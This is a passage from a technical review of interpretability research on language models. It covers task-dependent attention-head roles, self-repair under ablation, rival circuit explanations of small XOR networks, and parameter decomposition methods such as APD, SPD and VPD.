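Black and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits of analyzing networks through polytopes outweighed the drawbacks. The number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and they left open how to apply the idea to transformers, where attention multiplies activations from different positions. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, they added that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes.

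Later work suggests that single polytopes are too small to be units of meaning. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and gradually changed one set into the other. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in", the model's output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer switched on or off along the way, so most of the polytope boundaries crossed cannot have mattered much to the output. The large stable regions were absent in untrained models, and their edges became sharper with training and with model size. Gemma was an exception. In models that have such regions, the same small change to the residual stream can affect the output a great deal near an edge and very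 little elsewhere.

Researchers have since developed the idea in different ways. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses local geometry to decompose the activations of language models. The blogger agarriga writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that Sharkey's group gave up on sparse autoencoders and began to decompose weights instead.

### The same facts under two instructions

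Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested whether shared units behave differently when only the task changes. They used five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt specifies whether each of three connections between invented places is present: A → B, B → C and A → C. Under one instruction, the model must judge whether the first two are both present, forming a path from A to C through B. Under the other, it must judge whether the direct connection A → C is present. If the path exists but the direct connection does not, the right answer is "true" under the first instruction and "false" under the second. The facts are identical in both prompts, so any difference in what a unit does comes from the instruction.

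In each model they followed three attention heads, H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream, the residual site. They chose the heads partly for their contribution to the answer. At each site they found a direction that distinguishes the two instructions, and used one standard deviation along it as the unit of measurement. They then defined two quantities:

influence of i on j = (z_j⁺ − z_j⁻) / 4
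importance of i = m − m_i

Here z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the readings at site j after the experimenter shifts site i up and down by two units. If these readings are 0.3 and 0.1, the influence is 0.05. The margin m is the correct answer's logit (the model's raw score for it) minus the wrong answer's logit, and m_i is the margin after replacing the activations at site i with their average. Influence measures a unit's effect on later parts of the network, while importance measures its effect on the answer.

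In Falcon-H1-1.5B, H1's influence on H2 changed from −0.0145 under the path instruction to 0.001 under the direct instruction. H1's influence on H3 more than doubled, from 0.011 to 0.024, while its influence on the residual site fell from 0.045 to 0.035. These effects are small, since a shift of one standard deviation at H1 moves each later site by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

Mohapatra and Bassett compared whole patterns by treating the six influence values as one vector and the four importance values as another, then measuring the angle each vector turned when the instruction changed. An angle of 0 means that all the values changed by the same factor. In the four models they compared, the influence vector turned further than the importance vector, but in Falcon-H1-7B the difference was only 0.83 degrees.

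The comparison is weaker than it looks because the residual site accounts for 97.8 to 99.95 per cent of the squared length of the importance vectors. A vector with one dominant entry can hardly turn, even if that entry changes a lot. In Gemma, replacing the residual site reduced the margin by 8.04 logits under the path instruction and by 3.31 under the direct one, yet the importance vector turned by only about 4 degrees. Mohapatra and Bassett therefore repeated the comparison with the three heads alone:

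| Model | Extra rotation of influence, all sites | Rotation of influence, heads only | Rotation of importance, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2° | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0° | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2° | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.8° | 8.5° | 12.7° |

For the heads alone, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically clear. In Gemma, the heads' influence on each other had almost the same proportions under both instructions. The evidence that influence changes with the task is stronger than the evidence that it changes more than importance does.

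In another experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett changed one of the facts inside the model by adding the difference between the activations for "present" and "absent" at the position of the fact. In Gemma, this moved the answer by 13 to 17 logits more when the fact mattered to the task than when it did not, and in Qwen by 36 to 52 logits more. Any model that answers both questions correctly will show some difference of this kind, so the more informative result is that later activations account for much of it. Restoring those activations to their original values, at the positions that explain how to answer, removed about half of the difference in Gemma and nearly all of it in Qwen.

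### Switching the task inside the model

Changing the instruction also changes the words in the prompt, so a head might respond differently just because of the new words. To rule this out, Mohapatra and Bassett switched the task by editing the model's activations, without changing the prompt or the weights. They used two simpler instructions, one to report whether fact 1 is present and the other to report whether fact 2 is. The edit was the average difference between the activations before layer 12 under these two instructions. They calculated it from prompts where both instructions have the same answer, so that it would represent the task and not the answer.

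Adding the edit to prompts about fact 1 made Gemma and Qwen answer about fact 2, and subtracting it had the reverse effect. This worked on all 512 prompts for which the two answers differ. Random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers tested.

The heads also began to respond to the other fact. The table gives the average squared change in a head's output when the experimenters changed a fact from absent to present, with the written instruction always asking about fact 1:

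| Head | Fact 1, before edit | Fact 1, after edit | Fact 2, before edit | Fact 2, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 83.5 |
| Gemma H3 | 16.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen H2 | 23.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen H3 | 63.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 66.3 |

These heads were typical. Mohapatra and Bassett scored every head in both models from −1 to 1, with positive values for a shift towards the other fact. In the last third or so of the layers after the edit, the median score was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. The edit also changed how the four sites influenced each other, reducing the squared distance to the other task's influence pattern by 93.2 per cent in Gemma and 76.7 per cent in Qwen.

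However, H2 and H3 contribute little to the change in answer. The edit moved the margin by about 18 logits in Gemma and 48 in Qwen. Restoring either head to its original output moved the margin back by only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of that amount. Other units may cause most of the task switch, or so many units may carry the same information that restoring one makes little difference.

### Predicting how one head responds to another

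If the task changes how H2 affects H3, a description of this effect should be more accurate when it takes the task into account. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this with response maps. They shifted H2 up and down along two directions and recorded the resulting differences in the outputs of H2 (a₁ and a₂) and H3 (b₁ and b₂). From these they calculated the matrix

M = ½ (b₁a₁ᵀ/|a₁|² + b₂a₂ᵀ/|a₂|²)

Multiplying M by a change in H2 gives a predicted change in H3. Each prompt has one map with the task edit and one without it.

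They then replaced H2's output with its value from a prompt with one fact changed, and predicted the effect on H3. Using the map for the current condition instead of the average of the two maps reduced the mean squared error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but by only 5.0 per cent in Qwen.

If the error from predicting no change in H3 is set to 100, the map for the current condition has an error of about 18 in Gemma and 81 in Qwen, while the averaged map has errors of about 39 and 85. In Gemma, a linear map predicts most of what H2 does to H3, and knowing the task improves the prediction considerably. In Qwen, neither map predicts much, so the relation may be strongly non-linear, or the two directions may miss most of what matters. In both models, the current-condition map's advantage over the averaged map came almost entirely from the two facts that the instructions ask about. Each map was tested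 on the same prompt it was calculated from, so the result does not show that a map would work on a new prompt.

Another experiment used versions of Gemma and Qwen with additional training on graph questions. The instruction asked whether two connections were both present, so each connection could affect the answer only if the other was present. Mohapatra and Bassett made the same change to H2's output whether the other connection was present or absent, which tests context dependence directly because only the unit's surroundings differed. When the connection could affect the answer, H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when it could not. After comparison with scrambled versions of the change, however, the effect in Gemma was clearly positive for one of the two connections and slightly negative for the other.

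All these tasks are simple questions about three stated facts. Each influence value also includes everything that happens between two sites, so it does not show which parts make the influence depend on the task.

Mohapatra and Bassett compare their results with work by Mante and others on recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back as input. In models of decisions that depend on context, the dynamics of this feedback determine how the same sensory input contributes to the choice. The comparison shows that a network can respond to context in this way without separate units for each context. It is weak evidence about language models, though, because a transformer only passes activations forward through its layers within a single step.

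### What ablation misses when other units compensate

Network state also affects ablation, because removing a unit changes the input to every unit that follows it. Suppose unit a normally outputs 1, a backup unit outputs ReLU(1 − a), and the network adds the two. In the intact network the sum is 1 + 0 = 1. Removing a makes the backup output 1, so the sum is still 1. Removing only the backup also leaves the sum at 1. An experimenter who tested one unit at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters, even though removing both reduces the sum to 0.

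Researchers call such compensation self-repair. A well-known example occurs in GPT-2 Small when it must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Three attention heads, called name movers, help copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss, as their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

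Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and scoring the head by how much its effect grows. This score ranks a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead remove three other heads whose removal does similar damage, the score is no better than chance at finding the backups, so the backups depend on which heads are missing and not only on the amount of damage.

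A circuit can therefore be incomplete even when it describes the intact model correctly. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from the full model and from a circuit, then compared how the margin changed in each. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to a circuit without the backups reduced the difference between the two changes from 0.47 to 0.24. The method requires an initial set of heads to remove, and it was less accurate in other cases. Across twelve tests involving several kinds of head, the score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of how much each head contributed to the repair.

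Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across model families and sizes, although it was usually incomplete. Some of it comes from units that normally counteract the ablated one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that usually lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are ablated, these heads have less to suppress. Other heads contribute little until the ablation, then begin to help.

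It may seem that these units take on a new function when another unit fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they follow the same rule before and after. They studied four language models that judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for just over half of the total effect on the answer. They set the core to different values v and expressed each value as a dose:

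λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

Here a is the core's normal activation, a′ is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and m is the midpoint between them. A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps them.

For doses between 1 and −1, they found that a later neuron's contribution to the correct answer roughly follows a straight line:

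contribution = own + γλ

Suppose that own is 0.5 and γ is −2.5. In the intact model, the neuron lowers the margin by 2. It raises the margin by 0.5 when the core carries no signal, and by 3 when the signal is reversed. To an experimenter, the neuron would appear to compensate for the missing or reversed signal, although the same formula gives its effect in all three cases.

Of the 81 later directions tested (neurons and similar parts), 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The lines also predicted contributions at doses left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The weights alone partly predicted the size of the slopes, but not their sign. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

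This is good evidence that much apparent rescue is a continuous response that already exists in the intact model. It also fits the finding by Gong and colleagues that the backups help more as more name movers are removed. But the predictions were for doses between those used for the fit, and many smooth curves look straight over a short range. The responses levelled off beyond a full reversal. The main experiments cover only one task and one answer position, and they use directions chosen because they relate to truth and falsity.

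Zero ablation may also introduce a strong false signal where the experimenter meant to remove one. Under the dose formula, if the core's activations are 3 and 1, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which overshoots the reversed signal. If they are 10 and 9, the dose is −19. Replacing an activation with its average gives a dose near 0 over many examples, but the dose can still be large for individual ones.

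These effects can make comparisons between a reused unit's tasks misleading. A unit might contribute equally to two tasks but have backups for only one, so ablating it would make it seem to matter only to the task without backups. To separate a unit's normal contribution from the response to its loss, experimenters can ablate it while holding later units at their original activations. When Gong and colleagues held the eight known backups at their original activations after removing the name movers, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

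### A circuit with the task as a variable

The evidence from language models shows that a shared unit can affect later units in different ways, but not that an explanation has to include the whole network. In the three-neuron example, a response map for the current value of g predicts the effect of u perfectly, while the average of the two maps predicts no effect. The advantage over the average is even larger than in Gemma, yet a single formula with g as a variable predicts every case without including anything outside the small circuit.

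Much of what Mohapatra and Bassett found could have a similar explanation. A circuit might use a binary task signal to select fact 1 or fact 2, then pass on whether that fact is present. H2 and H3 would respond to different facts under different instructions but would always have the same function of reporting on the requested fact. This fits the almost symmetrical exchange of responses to the two facts and the finding that one fixed edit switches the task. If so, the task signal is an enabling constraint in Anderson's sense, but one with an identifiable source.

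Other results fit less well. In Qwen, about 23 per cent of the squared distance between the two influence patterns remained after the edit, so the edit does not reproduce the full effect of changing the instruction. Explaining the experiment with two connections also requires another variable, because the effect of one fact depends on whether the other is present.

A direct test would compare two ways of predicting H3's response to a change d in H2. The circuit account could use

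predicted change in H3 = (M₀ + sM₁)d

with matrices M₀ and M₁ estimated from one set of prompts and then kept fixed. The network account would add variables that summarise activity elsewhere in the model. Researchers could compare their predictions for new facts, new wordings and edits of half the usual strength. Mohapatra and Bassett themselves suggest testing response maps on new graphs and instructions without recalculating them for each prompt. If the additional variables did not improve these predictions, there would be no reason to include them.

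Prediction alone might not distinguish the circuit explanation from the network-level one, because activity elsewhere in the network usually changes along with the task. Researchers should also hold s constant while replacing other activations with values from different prompts, and then vary s while holding the others constant. The circuit account predicts that H3's response to the same change in H2 depends on s and not on the other activations. If the response changes with many other activations, and no small set of them accounts for the change, the case for a network-level explanation becomes much stronger. Researchers would have to choose the circuit's variables before this test, because if they added another after every failure, the circuit could eventually include the whole network.

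## Choosing among decompositions by conditions on the whole network

Several circuits may predict everything a shared unit does equally well. Autoencoders trained with different seeds divide the same layer into different latents, and different discovery methods select different circuits for the same task. One can list all the candidate explanations in a tiny network but not in a large one, which makes it hard to tell in a large network whether such disagreements come from imprecise methods or from lax standards for what counts as an explanation.

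In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for networks that compute simple logic functions. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria for a valid explanation.

### Rival explanations of one small network

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. A complete explanation must state which logic gates the network combines and which neurons compute them. Researchers can find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network.

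Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits by running every possible subgraph of the network by itself, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

Even a single neuron can have two interpretations that both fit all its activations. Suppose a neuron takes two binary inputs and outputs their sum. It is an OR gate if outputs above 0.5 count as "true", and an AND gate if only outputs above 1.5 do.

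For the algorithm-first strategy, they took two ways of computing XOR: "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, such as "A or B". To test a candidate, they patched the neurons and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different assignments of steps to neurons in total.

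Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy, excluding networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, which is mildly encouraging for large models whose units serve many tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of them.

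These counts overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection are counted separately. But the two XOR algorithms have different intermediate steps, and the same network passed the causal test for both. The tests are also easier to pass than those for a language model, since two binary inputs have only four combinations. A richer set of inputs might exclude many of the competing explanations, though nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

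### Several explanations that are good enough

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. They also describe a dispute about interventions on language models. Makelov and others warned that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, which researchers may then mistake for the mechanism. Wu and others replied that an explanation found this way can still predict and control the model's behaviour.

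This reply works as long as the rival explanations give the same answer for whatever one wants to predict. But they can give different predictions, as with the neuron that looks like both an OR gate and an AND gate. If it is an OR gate, raising its activation from 1 to 2 should make no difference, because both values mean "true". If it is an AND gate, the same change turns "false" into "true" and may change the output. An engineer who wants to edit the neuron needs to know which prediction is right.

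Choosing the smallest explanation does not solve the problem, because several explanations in these experiments were equally small. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria instead, such as requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. Parameter decomposition includes a requirement of this kind in its search.

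### Four conditions on the parts

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its activations. A transcoder has a different form from the MLP block it imitates, so it may produce the same outputs by a different computation. If one divides the weights into parts, every combination of the parts is still a network of the original form. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for parts that meet four conditions:

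- the parts add up to the network's weights;
- only a few of them are necessary on any one input;
- one can remove the others in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output;
- each part is as simple as possible.

The neuron that stores two features as opposites illustrates all four. Its weights are W = [1, −1], and one can divide them as

[1, −1] = [1, 0] + [0, −1]

For the input (0.8, 0), [1, 0] contributes 0.8 to the neuron's activation and [0, −1] contributes nothing, so removing all or half of [0, −1] leaves the output unchanged. For the input (0, 0.5), removing [1, 0] leaves the output unchanged. Each part serves one feature, although both belong to the same neuron.

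When both features are present, both parts are necessary. For the input (0.8, 0.5), the intact network returns (0.3, 0). Without [0, −1] it would return (0.8, 0), which is closer to the input, but the decomposition has to reproduce the network's errors too.

Other divisions add up to W but fail another condition. If W is split into [0.5, 0.5] + [0.5, −1.5], each part contributes 0.4 on the input (0.8, 0), so both parts are necessary even when only one feature is present.

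A more misleading division has two copies of [1, 0], one for inputs where the first feature has a strength of 0.8 and one for inputs where it has a strength of 0.5. It also contains [0, −1] and a remainder, [−1, 0], that makes the sum correct. Keeping only the designated part on each input always gives the correct activation. But also keeping the other copy on the input (0.8, 0) gives an activation of 1.6, so the division fails the condition about removing parts in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme version, a lookup table with one part for every training input, which reproduces every output but reveals nothing about how the network works.

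The last rival is to leave [1, −1] undivided. It is necessary whenever either feature is present, so inputs with a single feature still need only one part. It is also a rank-one matrix, meaning that it reads a single direction and writes a single direction, and no matrix other than zero has a lower rank. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each part that is necessary on n inputs:

penalty = n · log₂(1 + n)

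If each feature appears alone on 100 inputs, the undivided part has a penalty of 200 × 7.65 = 1,530, while the two separate parts have a total penalty of 2 × 100 × 6.66 = 1,332. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in practice. Some parts appeared to contribute to two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input was positive or negative along the direction the part reads.

### From attribution to adversarial removal

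Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed the earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each part in APD is a full set of weights for the network, so it can extend over several layers. They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over many layers. This mechanism could still be a single vector in the space of all weights.

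For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring parts and trains them to reproduce the original output. Two other loss terms make the parts sum to the original weights and keep their ranks low. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the parts to reproduce hidden activations, because the parts could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

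APD recovered the expected parts, with a small error, in three toy models. In the toy model of storage, it found one part for each feature. It also separated the functions in a model that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, and in a multi-layer version of that model. These last two results are harder to interpret now that other researchers dispute what the original model computes.

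APD has three weaknesses that later versions address. It estimates each part's effect from gradients, which can be inaccurate, for example when a response has levelled off. It also removes all the low-scoring parts at once, so it doesn't test other combinations. And because each part is as large as the network, 10,000 parts for a network with 28 million weights would require 280 billion numbers.

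Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses rank-one parts of individual weight matrices. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns contains 589,824 numbers, but a rank-one part of it needs only 1,536, half for the direction it reads and half for the direction it writes. Researchers can later group parts from different matrices. SPD also replaces the gradient estimate with a helper network that predicts the causal importance g of each part on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the fraction of a part that remains is

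m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always remains whole. If g is 0, any fraction may remain. If g is 0.5 and r is 0.2, the fraction is 0.6. Training rewards low importance values, but the output has to stay the same for whatever fractions come up.

Random removals rarely include the most harmful combinations. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, therefore adds a search for the values of r that do the most damage, and trains the parts to withstand them. Without this step, Bushnaq and colleagues could find removals of supposedly unimportant parts that made the model perform worse than random. VPD also introduces the penalty on frequently necessary parts.

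### Results in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embedding table. They decomposed all the weight matrices in the attention layers and MLP blocks. The decomposition contains about 10,000 parts with appreciable importance, and an average of 205 are necessary at each position in a text.

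With only the necessary parts, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12 per cent of its training. When random fractions of the other parts remain, the loss is 2.84, which the original model reached after about 27 per cent. The decomposition thus reproduces much of the model's behaviour but loses a good deal of what the model learned later in training.

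The adversarial test gives a less favourable result. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the output probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40 after 320 steps. Removing certain combinations of "unimportant" parts therefore completely changes the output.

But meeting this condition perfectly might be undesirable. In a network with superposition, circuits that are not in use still add a little interference. Suppose that 50 of them each add 0.01 to a value and another 50 each subtract 0.01. Their effects cancel, but an adversary who removes only those that subtract raises the value by 0.5. To withstand this, the explanation would have to list all 100 circuits as important. During evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same removals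 for every text in a batch, so that it exposes systematic faults more than quirks of a single input. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals that someone might realistically make, but have no exact rule for how much robustness is enough.

For a given number of active parts, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did. This held for three ways of counting parts, which matters because the two methods' parts differ in size. However, VPD, unlike most transcoders, is trained to reproduce the model's final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it still performed better when tested on a different objective from the one used in training.

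The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of parts available to VPD from half to four times the usual number, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 of them fired at least once in a million tokens. The number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the number available. The condition about removing parts in any combination explains the difference, because narrow copies of a general mechanism interfere with each other when more than one remains. A stable count is a good sign, though two runs could find different parts and still produce the same count.

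### Behaviours spread over several heads

VPD can also divide attention heads, which makes it directly relevant to reused units. How much a head attends to an earlier token depends on how well a query from the current position matches a key from the earlier one. VPD splits the weights that produce the queries and the keys, so the attention score becomes a sum over all pairs of a query part and a key part. Each pair contributes

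activation of query part × match between the parts × activation of key part

where the match depends on the head and on the distance between the tokens. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the match is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

Bushnaq and colleagues studied one layer with six attention heads. One head directs about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. Much of this behaviour comes from query part 316 and key part 329, which match best at short distances and are necessary at almost every position. Both parts have substantial weights in several heads. Removing query part 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query part made no noticeable difference. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from these tokens, although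 the evidence is weak.

The same query part also combines with key part 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary from head to head. So one head contributes to several behaviours, and each behaviour extends over several heads. The parts separate the two behaviours more clearly than the heads do, but query part 316 still serves both, and its contribution depends on the key part it is paired with.

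### A short account that leaves too much out

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of parts that explains this prediction. When they required only that the set work with everything else removed, the search found six parts. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make certain pronouns more likely. With these six alone, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the intact model.

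The explanation with six parts is simple and plausible, but an adversarial choice of which other parts to keep lowers the probability to less than 0.0005. A search for a set that withstands such choices returned 150 parts, and with these the probability remained at 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts fail to suppress pathways that lead to other predictions. Of the 150 parts, 95 also appeared at the same position in the explanation for "The prince lost".

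The six parts pass the test that Méloux and colleagues applied to circuits, which only requires a set of parts to give the right answer by itself. The stricter condition excludes an explanation that this test would accept. The condition might also exclude many of the XOR circuits. One could check this by running parameter decomposition on those tiny networks and counting how many of the known rival circuits remain.

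### Editing one part by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing one part. This part responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon that stands for eyes, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects on nearby tokens at the same level of success, but more on the rest of the data. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. They call their example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model had several specialised parts. The edit shows that the part's function is specific enough to use. But autoencoders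 held near their random starting points also supported accurate edits, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the decomposition is the right one.

### Shorter descriptions

The conditions on number and simplicity come from the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best description of some data is the shortest. Applied to a network, this means preferring parts that allow a short account of what the network uses on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues make it explicit when they group rank-one parts into larger ones. Each time a group is necessary, its cost is

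log₂ k + αr

where k is the number of groups, r is the number of rank-one parts in this group, and α is the weight given to size. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one group out of k.

With 10,000 ungrouped parts, naming one takes 13.3 bits, and naming the 205 that are necessary at an average position takes about 2,700. A lookup table with a separate part for each of a billion inputs would need only 30 bits per input, but this comparison is misleading because the formula leaves out the bits needed to list the billion parts. Leaving them out is reasonable when a fixed list serves a large dataset, but not when the list grows with the data. Requiring short descriptions of individual inputs therefore doesn't exclude lookup tables without another condition, and VPD excludes them by removing parts in any combination.

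The value of α also affects how many parts there are. Suppose that two of the 10,000 parts are each necessary on half of the inputs where the other is. Keeping them separate gives a shorter description if α is above 6.6, and merging them does if it is below. Nothing in the network determines α. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they didn't tune it carefully and relied mostly on the ungrouped parts, which were already easy to interpret.

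Researchers want to shorten the description of a computation, but these methods shorten the description of the weights it uses. Two parts of the same rank may have very different effects once their outputs pass through a non-linear function. Bushnaq and colleagues treat rank and frequency as substitutes for a general measure of computational simplicity, which nobody has yet.

### Using activations to narrow the choice

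Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone leave too many possible decompositions. Their method, published in September 2026, also uses rank-one parts but ties each of them to a feature in the activations. A sparse autoencoder and the decomposition share one list of latents, and a latent that fires also switches on the corresponding part of the weight matrix:

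output of the matrix ≈ Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Here x is the matrix's input, v_c is the direction that part c reads, u_c is the direction it writes, and g_c is 1 if the latent fires and 0 otherwise. The active parts must reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, which is over a hundred times the size of the model used for VPD. In one test, a language model was given four examples on which a part fires and one on which a different part fires, and had to identify the odd one out. For Gemma, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time with the new method and 20 per cent with VPD, which is no better than guessing. The firing of the new method's parts also overlapped less, averaging 0.03 compared with 0.44 for VPD. Adding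 the local objective to VPD improved its parts, but they were still worse than the new method's.

The method omits VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the weights and be independently removable, because these had mixed or negative effects when Cao and colleagues tried them. Apparently, parts can have recognisable meanings without meeting these conditions. But local tests of whether a part has a recognisable meaning do not show that explanations of different inputs fit together, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues include the removal condition. VPD's chance-level score also suggests that it failed to learn useful parts in this setting, so the comparison is better evidence of how hard VPD is to train on a single matrix in a large model than of the value of its conditions.

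Cao and colleagues also traced connections between parts in GPT-2 small on the name task. Without using labels from earlier studies, they found parts in several heads that match the functions researchers had already assigned to those heads, such as detecting a repeated name. This match is useful independent evidence, since many other decompositions that score well can't be checked against a known circuit.

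### What limits these methods

VPD has so far worked on a whole language model only at a very small scale, and even there it takes a lot of compute. Judging from its published dimensions, the helper network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Every training step also includes several steps of the adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues report that several settings need careful tuning for each new model, especially the weight of the penalty on importance and the two learning rates.

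All these methods also look for mechanisms whose weights sum to the network's weights. If two mechanisms both use a weight of 1, they cannot both contain the full weight, because the sum would be 2. The decomposition has to put the weight in a shared part, as may have happened with query part 316, or divide it between the two mechanisms. Either way, the result may not look like the mechanisms one had in mind.

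The effects of the parts don't necessarily add up, even though their weights do. If two parts each contribute 0.6 to a neuron that outputs ReLU(sum − 1), either part alone produces 0, but the two together produce 0.2. A list of parts does not describe this interaction. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their graphs show which parts influence one another on a particular prompt, but do not yet explain the computation. Their preliminary analysis suggests that interactions between parts may be simpler than the worst case.

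The most basic assumption is that a network has separable parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Only 205 of 10,000 parts are necessary at an average position, which is encouraging, but training rewards this outcome, and the loss still rises when the other parts are removed. A network might have fairly distinct mechanisms for some behaviours and many small, overlapping contributions for the rest. The conditions would then determine a clear decomposition for only some of the network's behaviour.

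### Whether the conditions belong in the explanation

The neuron with W = [1, −1] outputs 0.8 on the input (0.8, 0) because the first feature has a strength of 0.8 and a weight of 1. This explanation doesn't include the fact that [1, 0] and [0, −1] add up to W. That fact matters if someone asks why to describe the neuron with these parts instead of [0.5, 0.5] and [0.5, −1.5]. Most of the conditions likewise justify the choice of parts but don't cause the neuron's behavior.

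The condition about removal contributes more. Explaining an output by naming a few parts implies that the rest of the network makes little difference, which is a claim about the whole network. The six-part account of "her" is right about what those parts can do but wrong about the others. An explanation should therefore state which removals it withstands. For the 150 parts, saying that the prediction mostly survives a four-step search for harmful removals is more informative than calling the explanation faithful.

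An explanation of one part may also need to mention others because a part's contribution on a particular input can depend on the network state. For example, query part 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the output only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because the key parts that match it respond to those words. Explaining this query part requires naming two key parts, but not describing the whole network.

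A parameter decomposition might split the weights of neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 among separate mechanisms for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Researchers would have to justify this division by testing it on the whole network, for instance by checking that removing the car mechanism leaves the classification of cats unchanged, whatever else they remove with it. If the division passed, they could explain the neuron's response to a car by describing the car mechanism and the later units that use its output.
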